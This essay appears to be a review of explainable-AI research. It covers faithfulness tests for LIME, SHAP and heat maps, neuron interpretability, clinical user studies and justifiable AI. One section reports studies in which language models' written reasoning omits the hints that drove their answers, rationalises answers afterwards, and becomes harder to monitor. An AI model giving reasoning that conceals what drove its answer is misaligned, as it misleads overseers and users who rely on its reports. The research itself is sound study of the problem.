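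An answer that stays the same when one of its stated reasons is removed is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem. A diagnosis based on fever, low oxygen and a shadow on an X-ray may stay the same without any one of them, even though all three contributed. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected a larger share of ChatGPT's wrong answers than the share of its right answers they made wrong. But ChatGPT had only 8 wrong answers to correct, and for the other two models the difference was within the margin of error.

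A second test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. This erases everything the network learned, so a faithful explanation should change completely. Afroogh and colleagues report that Adebayo and colleagues tried this on heat maps, and also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Some methods still produced similar-looking maps. Guided BackProp, which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to sharpen their Grad-CAM maps, was a particularly clear case. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects will look sensible whatever the network has learned. The test can only rule methods out, because a map might change with the weights and still be wrong about the trained network.

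In a third kind of test, researchers use a model whose rule they already know and check whether the method recovers it. In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that could use at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words that mattered. This is good evidence for LIME on simple models but weaker evidence for complicated ones. Günther and colleagues cite a proof that SHAP values and counterfactuals carry no information about a model's behaviour unless the model is simple enough.

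### Checking outputs or stating limits

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to explain black boxes to their users. They want qualified experts to check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify the systems that do well. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed for decades because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands how. Developers could still use LIME and SHAP to find bugs.

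They exempt interpretable models from this criticism because people can read such models without a second model to explain them. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to the EBM or the three-rule list for predicting rearrest. Afroogh and colleagues say that people could prefer simple models where these perform adequately.

Their most ambitious argument is a supposed paradox. Like Rudin, they hold that an explanatory model that matched the black box completely would be superfluous. If the match is incomplete, they argue, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two relate, then a fourth, and so on forever.

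The second half of this argument seems wrong. A street map leaves out most of a city, but people need only know its scale and what it omits, not have a second map to explain it. Similarly, a doctor using LIME needs to know how far its fitted line departs from the model's predictions for patients like hers, and someone can measure that without building a third model. Afroogh and colleagues define the explanations they attack as either unfaithful or of *unknown* faithfulness, and testing can show how faithful the unknown ones are.

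They reject the compromise of having specialists check the explanations, because a specialist's approval doesn't make an unfaithful explanation faithful. This argument is right, but it only rules out checking explanations by eye.

Günther and colleagues share many of the worries about explanations given on their own but would keep the methods. They propose that providers attach an "explanation card" to each explanation, stating where the explanation holds and what people may not conclude from it. In their sample card, a bank advises a loan applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The bank adds that this will work as long as she keeps more than that amount in savings and doesn't open a checking account. It also tells her that her housing makes no difference, but a new job or another dependant might.

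To write such a card, the bank has to find lower and upper limits, *l* and *u*, around the suggested record such that

$$f(x)\ge t \quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } l<x<u$$

where *f* is the model's score and *t* is the cut-off for approval. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with no such region, and no comparable region around the applicant's present record, is uninformative about the model's behaviour.

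The card for SHAP uses the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. For a feature such as age, it plots how much SHAP attributes to age in each patient's prediction. It then adds two lines showing the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the software varies each patient's age. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as showing how age affects the prediction.

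The cards are a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows whether an explanation is faithful, though the examples are easy. The loan model was a decision tree, which the bank could perhaps have shown to the applicant. With a large network, the advice might hold only in a tiny region, and the card would mainly warn people not to use the explanation. Günther and colleagues accept this, and a clear warning is better than a misleading number. They leave testing whether the cards reduce misreadings to future work.

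### What a language model writes about its answer

Many language models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested whether these steps reveal what drove the answer. They biased the prompts, for instance by suggesting an answer or by including sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the bias systematically changed the models' answers, but the written steps never mentioned it.

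In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models' reasoning acknowledged the hints that affected their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. The rate was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for hints that appealed to the model's consistency with an earlier answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a doctor who reads only the final answer would miss most of them. The overall rates are approximate, since three ways of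 classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Afolabi and colleagues also added hints to their medical questions. A correct hint brought all three models to 99 or 100 per cent accuracy. A wrong one had these effects:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Followed a wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
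| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

These models could usually answer correctly but switched to a wrong answer when the prompt contained one. In a hospital, that answer might be a colleague's mistaken guess in the patient's notes, and the doctor might then take the model's fluent medical argument for it as a second opinion. More encouragingly, when Afolabi and colleagues put the right option in the same position in every sample question, the models hardly ever followed the pattern to a wrong answer.

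Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), cited in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), found that models also rationalise answers after the fact when given realistic, unbiased prompts rather than artificial planted hints, at rates that varied widely between models. A hospital also cannot check the reasoning by asking the same question several times. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which evaluates models on 150 medical exam questions, reports that consistent answers can come from quite different reasoning.

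Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach an answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), work from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model can't do the task without it, while other researchers found models that kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Researchers can test whether a model needs its written steps by inserting mistakes or replacing the steps with meaningless filler, as in the experiments described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the steps. The written steps of a long dose calculation are therefore likely to be a better guide to what the model computed than those of an easy diagnosis.

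Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to examine the activity inside the network.

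### Reading single neurons

A neuron is a small unit in a network that combines its inputs into a single number. Many researchers had stopped trying to interpret neurons individually, because each seemed to respond to unrelated things, and had turned to sparse autoencoders instead. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that this was largely a mistake. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neurons had one main job when their positive and negative outputs were counted separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

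Cammarata thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated functions developed from a single one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one function.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which then predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which probably made the task easier.

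Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what makes a model's neurons fire and what those neurons add to its output, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron had two uses that looked unrelated but shared an output, the name "John". It added the name for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

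These results make it more plausible that people will one day be able to interpret a large network, but they are mostly about neurons in general, not why a model reached a particular decision. Suppose a school uses a language model to mark essays, and a pupil wants to know whether she lost marks for her dialect. Knowing that some neuron responds to dialect doesn't answer her question. Someone would have to change that neuron's output, mark the essay again and see whether the grade changed. Even that might not settle it, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If a grade also depends on many neurons, changing one could leave the grade the same even if dialect had affected it.

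The number of neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need for each token (roughly, each word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An essay contains hundreds of tokens, so even if every neuron had a perfect label, somebody would still have to work out which of a huge number of activations affected the grade.

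Labelled neurons may be useful sooner for monitoring. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Detecting harmful text falls far short of what Orgad and colleagues think a radiologist needs, which is to know whether a diagnosis depended on clinically relevant features.

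### What a mature method would have to show

A faithful explanation should at least let a doctor predict what the model would do if the patient's record were different. Before a hospital installs an explanation method, the vendor should therefore state which changes doctors can predict from the explanations, and for which patients. The vendor and the hospital should also agree beforehand on how often those predictions may be wrong.

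The test then has to change something and compare the result with the prediction. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* explains that a panel of doctors can't replace this step because a model's answer can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning did not cause it. The hospital could also ask for copies of the model with planted faults, such as one that treats asthma as protective. Testers who don't know which copies are faulty should be able to pick them out from the explanations alone. Patients near the cut-off need a separate error rate, because an average over everyone could hide frequent mistakes about them.

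Even if the explanations passed the checks on the vendor's test set, the hospital would have to repeat those checks on its own patients' records, and again whenever the vendor updated the model. If the explanation for a patient missed the agreed limit, the screen should show no explanation. The medical director should be required to switch the explanations off if they failed too often.

An EBM or a short rule list needs much less of this testing because its explanation is the calculation itself. A vendor selling a black box with explanations attached would have to do all of the testing to offer the hospital comparable assurance.

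## Whether explanations help people decide

An explanation can match the model exactly and still not help the doctor who reads it. Researchers rarely check whether explanations help. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 mentioned anything like a user test in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, reported a study with people.

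The true share is probably higher, because the search missed papers that described their user tests in other words. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that about a fifth evaluated their methods with users. That is still low for a field that aims to make AI understandable to people, and many of the studies are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Others recruited students when the intended users were experts such as doctors or pilots, or only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

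### What an explanation adds to advice

Measuring what an explanation contributes requires comparing advice that includes an explanation with the same advice alone. Suppose emergency doctors judge 70 of 100 pneumonia cases correctly on their own, 78 with a model's advice, and 79 with both the advice and an explanation. A vendor could truthfully report that doctors with explainable AI did nine points better than doctors without it, even though eight of those points came from the advice.

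Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, makes both comparisons in a meta-analysis of 27 articles. All the studies measured the share of decisions that people got right, but their tasks and participants differed a lot. Haag divides each difference between groups by the typical spread in participants' scores. If scores typically vary by about 10 percentage points around the average, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

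| Advice with an explanation, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With that spread, advice and explanation together are worth about five points, and the explanation accounts for less than one of them.

Even 0.09 may overstate the effect. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers had dropped participants after assigning them to groups or didn't say how they had assigned them. The average effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and the interval, from −0.01 to 0.15, includes zero. In the comparison with no AI, the more careful studies found, if anything, larger benefits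 (0.62 against 0.37). So there is good evidence that AI advice helps people, and much weaker evidence that explaining the advice helps them further.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature scores and heat maps had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the studies used post hoc methods, so the results provide little evidence about the interpretable models that Rudin recommends. They also don't show that counterfactuals fail at what Wachter and colleagues wanted them for, since a rejected applicant can use one to contest a decision without getting better at predicting who repays loans.

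Explanations can also have large effects even when the average effect is near zero. If an explanation makes people follow advice more often whether the advice is right or wrong, the gains and losses may roughly cancel out. Researchers therefore need to report results for right and wrong advice separately.

### Two medical experiments

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right on 10 of them. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in their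 accuracy, in percentage points, compared with judging without AI.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, the net benefit of the explanation is

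$$4.8\,p-6.5\,(1-p)$$

When the AI is right in 10 cases out of 12, the explanation's benefit is 2.9 points, which is the difference between the last and first rows of the table. The benefit falls to zero when the AI is right about 58 per cent of the time, and below that the explanation does harm. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate AI, but they might become more wary. It also treats mistaking a melanoma for a mole as no worse than the opposite error.

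Lay people were poor judges of the explanations. When the AI was right, the written explanations had a bigger advantage over the heat maps and similar images if dermatologists had rated the explanations low in quality. This suggests that people responded more to fluent prose than to the medical content.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without AI help, their first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy.

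The accounts of the published version agree. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article by Zewe from MIT's news office, reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors and did best with the prediction alone. The advantage of the prediction alone may not hold for physicians outside this group. The 8.1-point gap between the written explanation and the bare prediction has an interval from −20.7 to 4.4, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) also reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

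The finding that physicians resist bad advice is also less secure than it sounds, because people who are wrong almost nine times in ten have little accuracy to lose. Bad advice will usually just replace one wrong answer with another. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence. The students did the same task and outperformed the physicians only when the AI was right.

Other studies have found that AI advice can mislead doctors even when it comes with an explanation or a citation. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose own answer was wrong adopted a language model's correct advice 77 per cent of the time when it came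 with a supporting citation, up from 34 per cent without one. But physicians whose own answer was right resisted incorrect advice only 35 per cent of the time when it came with a citation, down from 92 per cent. Over-reliance is therefore also a problem for designs like Wehnert's, which would show doctors sources that support an answer instead of explaining how the model reached it.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each in their own words, using a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw a different kind of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or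 step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five were no more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis.

The interval around the 7.2-point estimate runs from 0.3 to 14.2. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for physicians' traits, such as experience and computer skills, the estimate fell only slightly, to 7.0 points, but the interval widened to between −0.9 and 14.9, which includes zero.

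GPT-4's diagnoses were also more accurate in the step-by-step group, with 80 per cent correct compared with 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. That difference could raise the group's score by up to five percentage points even if nobody read the reasoning. In the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI made the most difference. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI's output was correct, the reasoning still had an advantage.

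The researchers believe that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the AI's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time with the reasoning, 30.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis and 80 per cent with the list. The reasoning did make them readier to accept correct diagnoses, but mainly when the explanation contained errors. They then agreed with the AI 94 per cent of the time, against about 81 per cent with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 made errors on different cases in different formats, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that the reasoning persuaded radiologists more than it helped them check carefully.

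### Why the results differ

The two experiments' results for doctors may be compatible. Xu and colleagues' interval for the effect of a written explanation on physicians, compared with a bare prediction, ends at a gain of 4.4 points, and Spitzer and colleagues' interval for radiologists begins at a gain of 0.3. A benefit of one to four points would fit both. It would also fit *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 per cent with plain AI support and 82.7 per cent with explanations. Of those dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, but 20 did worse.

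If the difference is real, it could have several causes besides the accuracy of the AI's output. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, while most of the primary care physicians could not name the skin diseases unaided. The radiologists also had a written description of the patient to compare with the AI's reasoning, whereas Xu and colleagues' participants had only a photograph. Finally, GPT-4 produced both the reasoning and the diagnosis for the radiologists, while in the skin experiments one model made the prediction and a version of GPT-4 then generated an argument for it, even when the prediction was wrong.

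Many of these differences affect whether the user can check the explanation. Xu suggests something similar in the Columbia University biomedical informatics department's account of the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. An expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, but a beginner may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this idea in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave students questions from the American law school admission test, where everything a reader needs to judge an argument is on the page. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only its answer scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5 per cent, which was better than the AI. The students who saw explanations also corrected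 47.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer. On visual puzzles, where a verbal explanation is harder to match to the shapes, neither explanations nor heat maps significantly improved on showing the AI's answer alone. However, each group had only 20 students, and the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the two tasks.

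Checking an explanation also takes time. An emergency doctor with eleven patients waiting may know enough to find the error in a paragraph about pneumonia but have only a few seconds to read it.

It also matters whether people see the AI's diagnosis before making their own. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, some participants saw it first and others made their own diagnosis first. Seeing it first tended to increase the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before the software shows its own, though final accuracy was about the same in either order. By contrast, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis only if they arrived before physicians had formed a hypothesis. These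 findings are compatible, because people who are more open to advice will gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice.

### Feedback, persuasion and confidence

People might learn to use explanations better if they found out when the AI had been wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, a re-analysis of 74 studies first released in December 2025. They ask whether a person with AI did better than whichever of the two was more accurate alone. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists did not meet this demanding standard, because GPT-4 alone outscored every group of them.

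In studies that gave people explanations but no feedback on the right answers, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect of −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, the effect was 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Berger and colleagues stress that these results are correlational. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned only some participants to receive it, so the studies with feedback may simply have used tasks where people and AI combine well.

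An experiment with feedback after every decision was less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a language model's prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but a follow-up analysis suggested that much of the increase came from following it when it was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without increasing reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Twenty decisions with feedback may be too few to learn from, so Berger and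 colleagues could still be right about longer periods of use.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students answered visual puzzles three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. In Xu and colleagues' study, however, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations than without AI, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague. For lay people, written explanations of wrong predictions made the match worse. So a hospital can't find out whether explanations work by asking staff how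 helpful or reassuring they are.

### The trial a hospital would need

Before putting explanations on the screen, the hospital would need to compare at least three groups of its own emergency doctors: one working without the model, one with its advice, and one with its advice and an explanation. The last two groups must get the same advice on every case, or the trial will have the same problem as the radiology experiment. A fourth group could see the advice with a fluent paragraph that contains no information about how the model reached it. If that paragraph changed decisions as much as the real explanation did, the explanation would be working by persuasion.

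The trial should use old cases, so that no patient is at risk, and give doctors the full notes and about as much time as they get on a shift. It should include wrong advice far more often than Xu and colleagues' study, where lay participants saw it on two of twelve images, and some of the mistakes should be like the one about asthma. A panel of specialists should decide the right answer for each case, because the recorded outcomes can mislead. The asthmatic patients in the old records usually survived, so scoring doctors by survival would reward them for following the model's worst advice, and feedback based on survival would teach them to follow it.

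If the doctors record a decision before they see the advice, the hospital can calculate two rates for each group:

- how often doctors who were wrong switched to correct advice
- how often doctors who were right kept their decision when the advice was wrong

A good explanation raises the first rate without lowering the second. The hospital should then weight the results by how often the model is right in practice, because a trial with extra mistakes exaggerates their effect. It should also weight them by how much harm each kind of error does, since wrongly sending a patient home is usually worse than wrongly keeping her for a night.

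Asking doctors to decide first may itself protect them from bad advice. If the finished software will show its advice immediately, some doctors in the trial should also see it immediately. The hospital can't calculate the two rates for these doctors, but it can compare their accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong with that of doctors who worked without the model.

The trial would also have to be large. If the true benefit of explanations is Haag's 0.09, then by a standard calculation, a trial that gives each doctor only one form of support would need roughly 1,900 doctors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. No emergency department has that many. The trial would need fewer doctors if each worked with explanations on some cases and without them on others, but what doctors learn from the explanations may affect their later decisions without them. Randomising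 the order helps the hospital measure this problem but doesn't remove it. A vendor that sells the same software to many hospitals is better placed to pay for a trial across all of them.

The trial could be smaller if the hospital wanted explanations for another purpose, such as helping patients contest decisions. It would then need to show only that explanations don't make doctors much more likely to follow wrong advice. The hospital should decide beforehand how large an increase it would tolerate, publish its analysis plan, and report every doctor it excludes. Failures to take such steps raised the risk of bias in many of the studies Haag reviewed. If the increase exceeds the hospital's limit, doctors should see the advice without the explanation, and patients who want to contest a decision can receive the explanation separately.

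## Justifiable AI: its aims and designs

A patient who contests her discharge could receive a perfectly faithful explanation of the model's advice and still not know whether going home was right for her. Babic and colleagues think the hospital owes her an answer to that question and can give one even if nobody can see inside the model.

### The argument from motivating and normative reasons

They illustrate their central distinction with a case that involves no AI. John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood for the first time because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains what he did. But his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone at risk, so on balance the normative reasons were against donating.

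Applied to AI, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge whether a decision is acceptable, people need normative reasons. Knowing what led to the decision is neither necessary nor sufficient.
2. Post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP promise motivating reasons, because people who use them expect to learn what drove the model.
3. These methods can't keep the promise, because they only fit a simpler model to the output afterwards. They don't supply good normative reasons either, since fitting a model is a technical process that doesn't reliably track moral considerations.
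4. People can give normative reasons for a decision without opening the black box.
5. Decision subjects therefore have a claim to a justification, not an explanation, and people can trust a reliable and justifiable model that nobody can explain.

The third step of the argument is too strong. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared post hoc methods in 2022 to a court clerk who says a prisoner was denied parole because of his orange shirt. Some post hoc explanations are that bad, but LIME did well when its developers tested it on simple classifiers. Babic and colleagues also accept that machines don't generally have discernible motives, so a model's "motivating reason" can only mean whatever caused its output.

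The argument doesn't depend on post hoc methods failing, because even a faithful explanation, like the one about asthma, isn't a justification. It depends more on its first step, the claim that people can judge a decision without knowing what caused it.

Babic and colleagues defend this step with an imaginary algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. It is simple, transparent and weighs the right factors in the right way, except that it cuts a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so understanding isn't sufficient for trust. That is true, but the example also shows that explanations can expose flaws. Anyone who read the rule would immediately notice the penalty for driving a red sports car, whereas someone who looked only at who had received kidneys could easily miss it.

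*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) says that people ask "why?" about automated decisions because they worry that the system may have used the wrong criteria, such as ones that discriminate against foreigners. The paper treats the question as a request for a justification, which seems right. But a list of good reasons for the decision won't settle the worry, because it doesn't show which criteria the system used.

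### The appeal-court analogy

Babic and colleagues' main analogy is with appeal judges. In American federal courts, an appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the trial judge made a legal error. The appeal judge reviews the reasons in the written opinion without trying to work out what actually motivated the trial judge. On Babic and colleagues' account, it makes no legal difference if the trial judge is a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, as long as the stated reasons are sound.

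They give two reasons for this practice. More than one legal route often leads to the same decision, and even the judge may not know the true causes. Psychological research supports the second reason. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites work in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes researchers had secretly altered.

Courts do sometimes consider motives. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, but treat this as an extreme exception. The exception is wider than they suggest. A judge with a personal stake in a case is supposed to step aside, and a higher court can order a new hearing because a judge was biased, however good the written reasons are. Appeal judges can concentrate on stated reasons partly because other rules deal with the worst motives. A hospital that followed the analogy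 fully would also need such a rule, for example a check for unacceptable criteria before anyone writes justifications.

A bank can check in seconds whether its loan model gives a different result when only the applicant's race is changed, but nobody can make a judge decide the same case again with only the defendant's race changed. The result doesn't settle whether the model is fair. A model that ignores race can still be biased, and Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) point out in *Transparency as design publicity* that a model may use race because its developers were trying to make its errors fairer.

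A trial judge writes her own reasons, and people can hold her to them in later cases. But if a hospital administrator writes the reasons for a model's output, those reasons don't constrain what the model does with the next patient.

Reviewing decisions one at a time can also miss bias that shows up only across many of them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) discusses a study of judges who received recommendations, based on risk scores, on whether to consider defendants for alternative punishment. Among defendants with the same score, Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer. The judges didn't have to justify choosing a prison sentence within the guidelines over an alternative. The study can't show why they decided as they did, or whether requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap. But even with the gap, a judge could probably have given a respectable reason for almost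 any single sentence.

### The kidney queue

In Babic and colleagues' main example of a justification, Tom needs a kidney and learns that an automated system has put him low in the queue. They think a LIME or SHAP explanation would help him little. A justification would start with how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good-quality life he could expect compared with other patients. It might also include principles that hold whatever the consequences, such as that race and religion must never count.

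Babic and colleagues then consider an extreme version of the case, with 100 patients, 50 white and 50 Black. The Black patients are all aged 20 to 30 and in good health. The white patients are all aged 50 to 60 and in poor health. The system ranks the white patients 1 to 50 and the Black patients 51 to 100. Tom, who is Black, is ranked 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this ranking.

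Whether the order is justifiable depends on what "poor health" means. If it means that the white patients would gain little from a transplant, there is no acceptable reason to put them first. But if it means that they would soon die without one, a rule of treating the sickest first would put them at the front, and Babic and colleagues accept a similar rule for a flu outbreak.

They also consider the reply that the queue came from a series of coin flips. A fair lottery treats everyone alike, whatever order it happens to produce. They think a lottery might be a justifiable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but that it is normally the wrong way to allocate organs. The reply has a more basic problem. The chance that a fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first is

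$$\frac{1}{\binom{100}{50}}\approx\frac{1}{10^{29}}$$

Tom would therefore be right not to believe the story about coin flips without evidence. The hospital would have to show how it had drawn up the queue, which is an explanation in this reference's sense. It couldn't defend a process it knew nothing about, but a reliable record of the draw would be enough. It wouldn't have to describe the inside of a neural network.

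The flu example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest first, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. Babic and colleagues say that the rule may still be justified if the white patients were sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's measure often missed illness in Black patients. So the fourth step of their argument holds only in part. People can debate which principles should govern a decision without opening the black box, but they often need to know something about what happened to judge whether the decision met those principles.

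### Evidence and arguments for a single output

Babic and colleagues do not specify exactly what a justification should look like. Other supporters of justifiable AI have proposed several designs, which differ so much that a hospital could adopt one without providing anything the others require.

Wehnert, writing about legal work, wants software to back up a language model's claims with real documents. She describes two methods. In the first, the software finds relevant documents and the language model extracts the passages that support its answer, so the method works only if the model extracts them properly. In the second, a separate program searches trusted sources for passages related to the claim, classifies each as supporting or contradicting it, and shows the user both kinds. Users can also inspect the document collection.

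Suppose a language model tells a lawyer that her client can cancel a contract. Wehnert's design would show the lawyer a statute that appears to allow it, and perhaps a later court ruling that limits the statute, so that she could read both and decide. Wehnert acknowledges that errors in the search or the classification can affect the final decision. If the software misses the ruling, the lawyer sees one-sided evidence in a format that suggests balance. Wehnert's position paper includes no user tests, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gives some support for showing both sides. In that study, only a dual explanation helped people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

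A more ambitious design adds a second model that generates an argument for the first model's output. If the first model recommended keeping a patient in hospital, the second, trained on medical and ethical texts, would give reasons why this is the right decision for her. It would not describe how the first model worked.

Defenders of this design see that as an advantage, because accurate models often use stand-ins for what matters. For example, the first model might rely on a patient's postcode, which happens to predict whether she has relatives nearby. An explanation for keeping her in hospital would cite the postcode, which sounds like a bad reason, while a justification would be that she has nobody to look in on her, which is a good reason if true.

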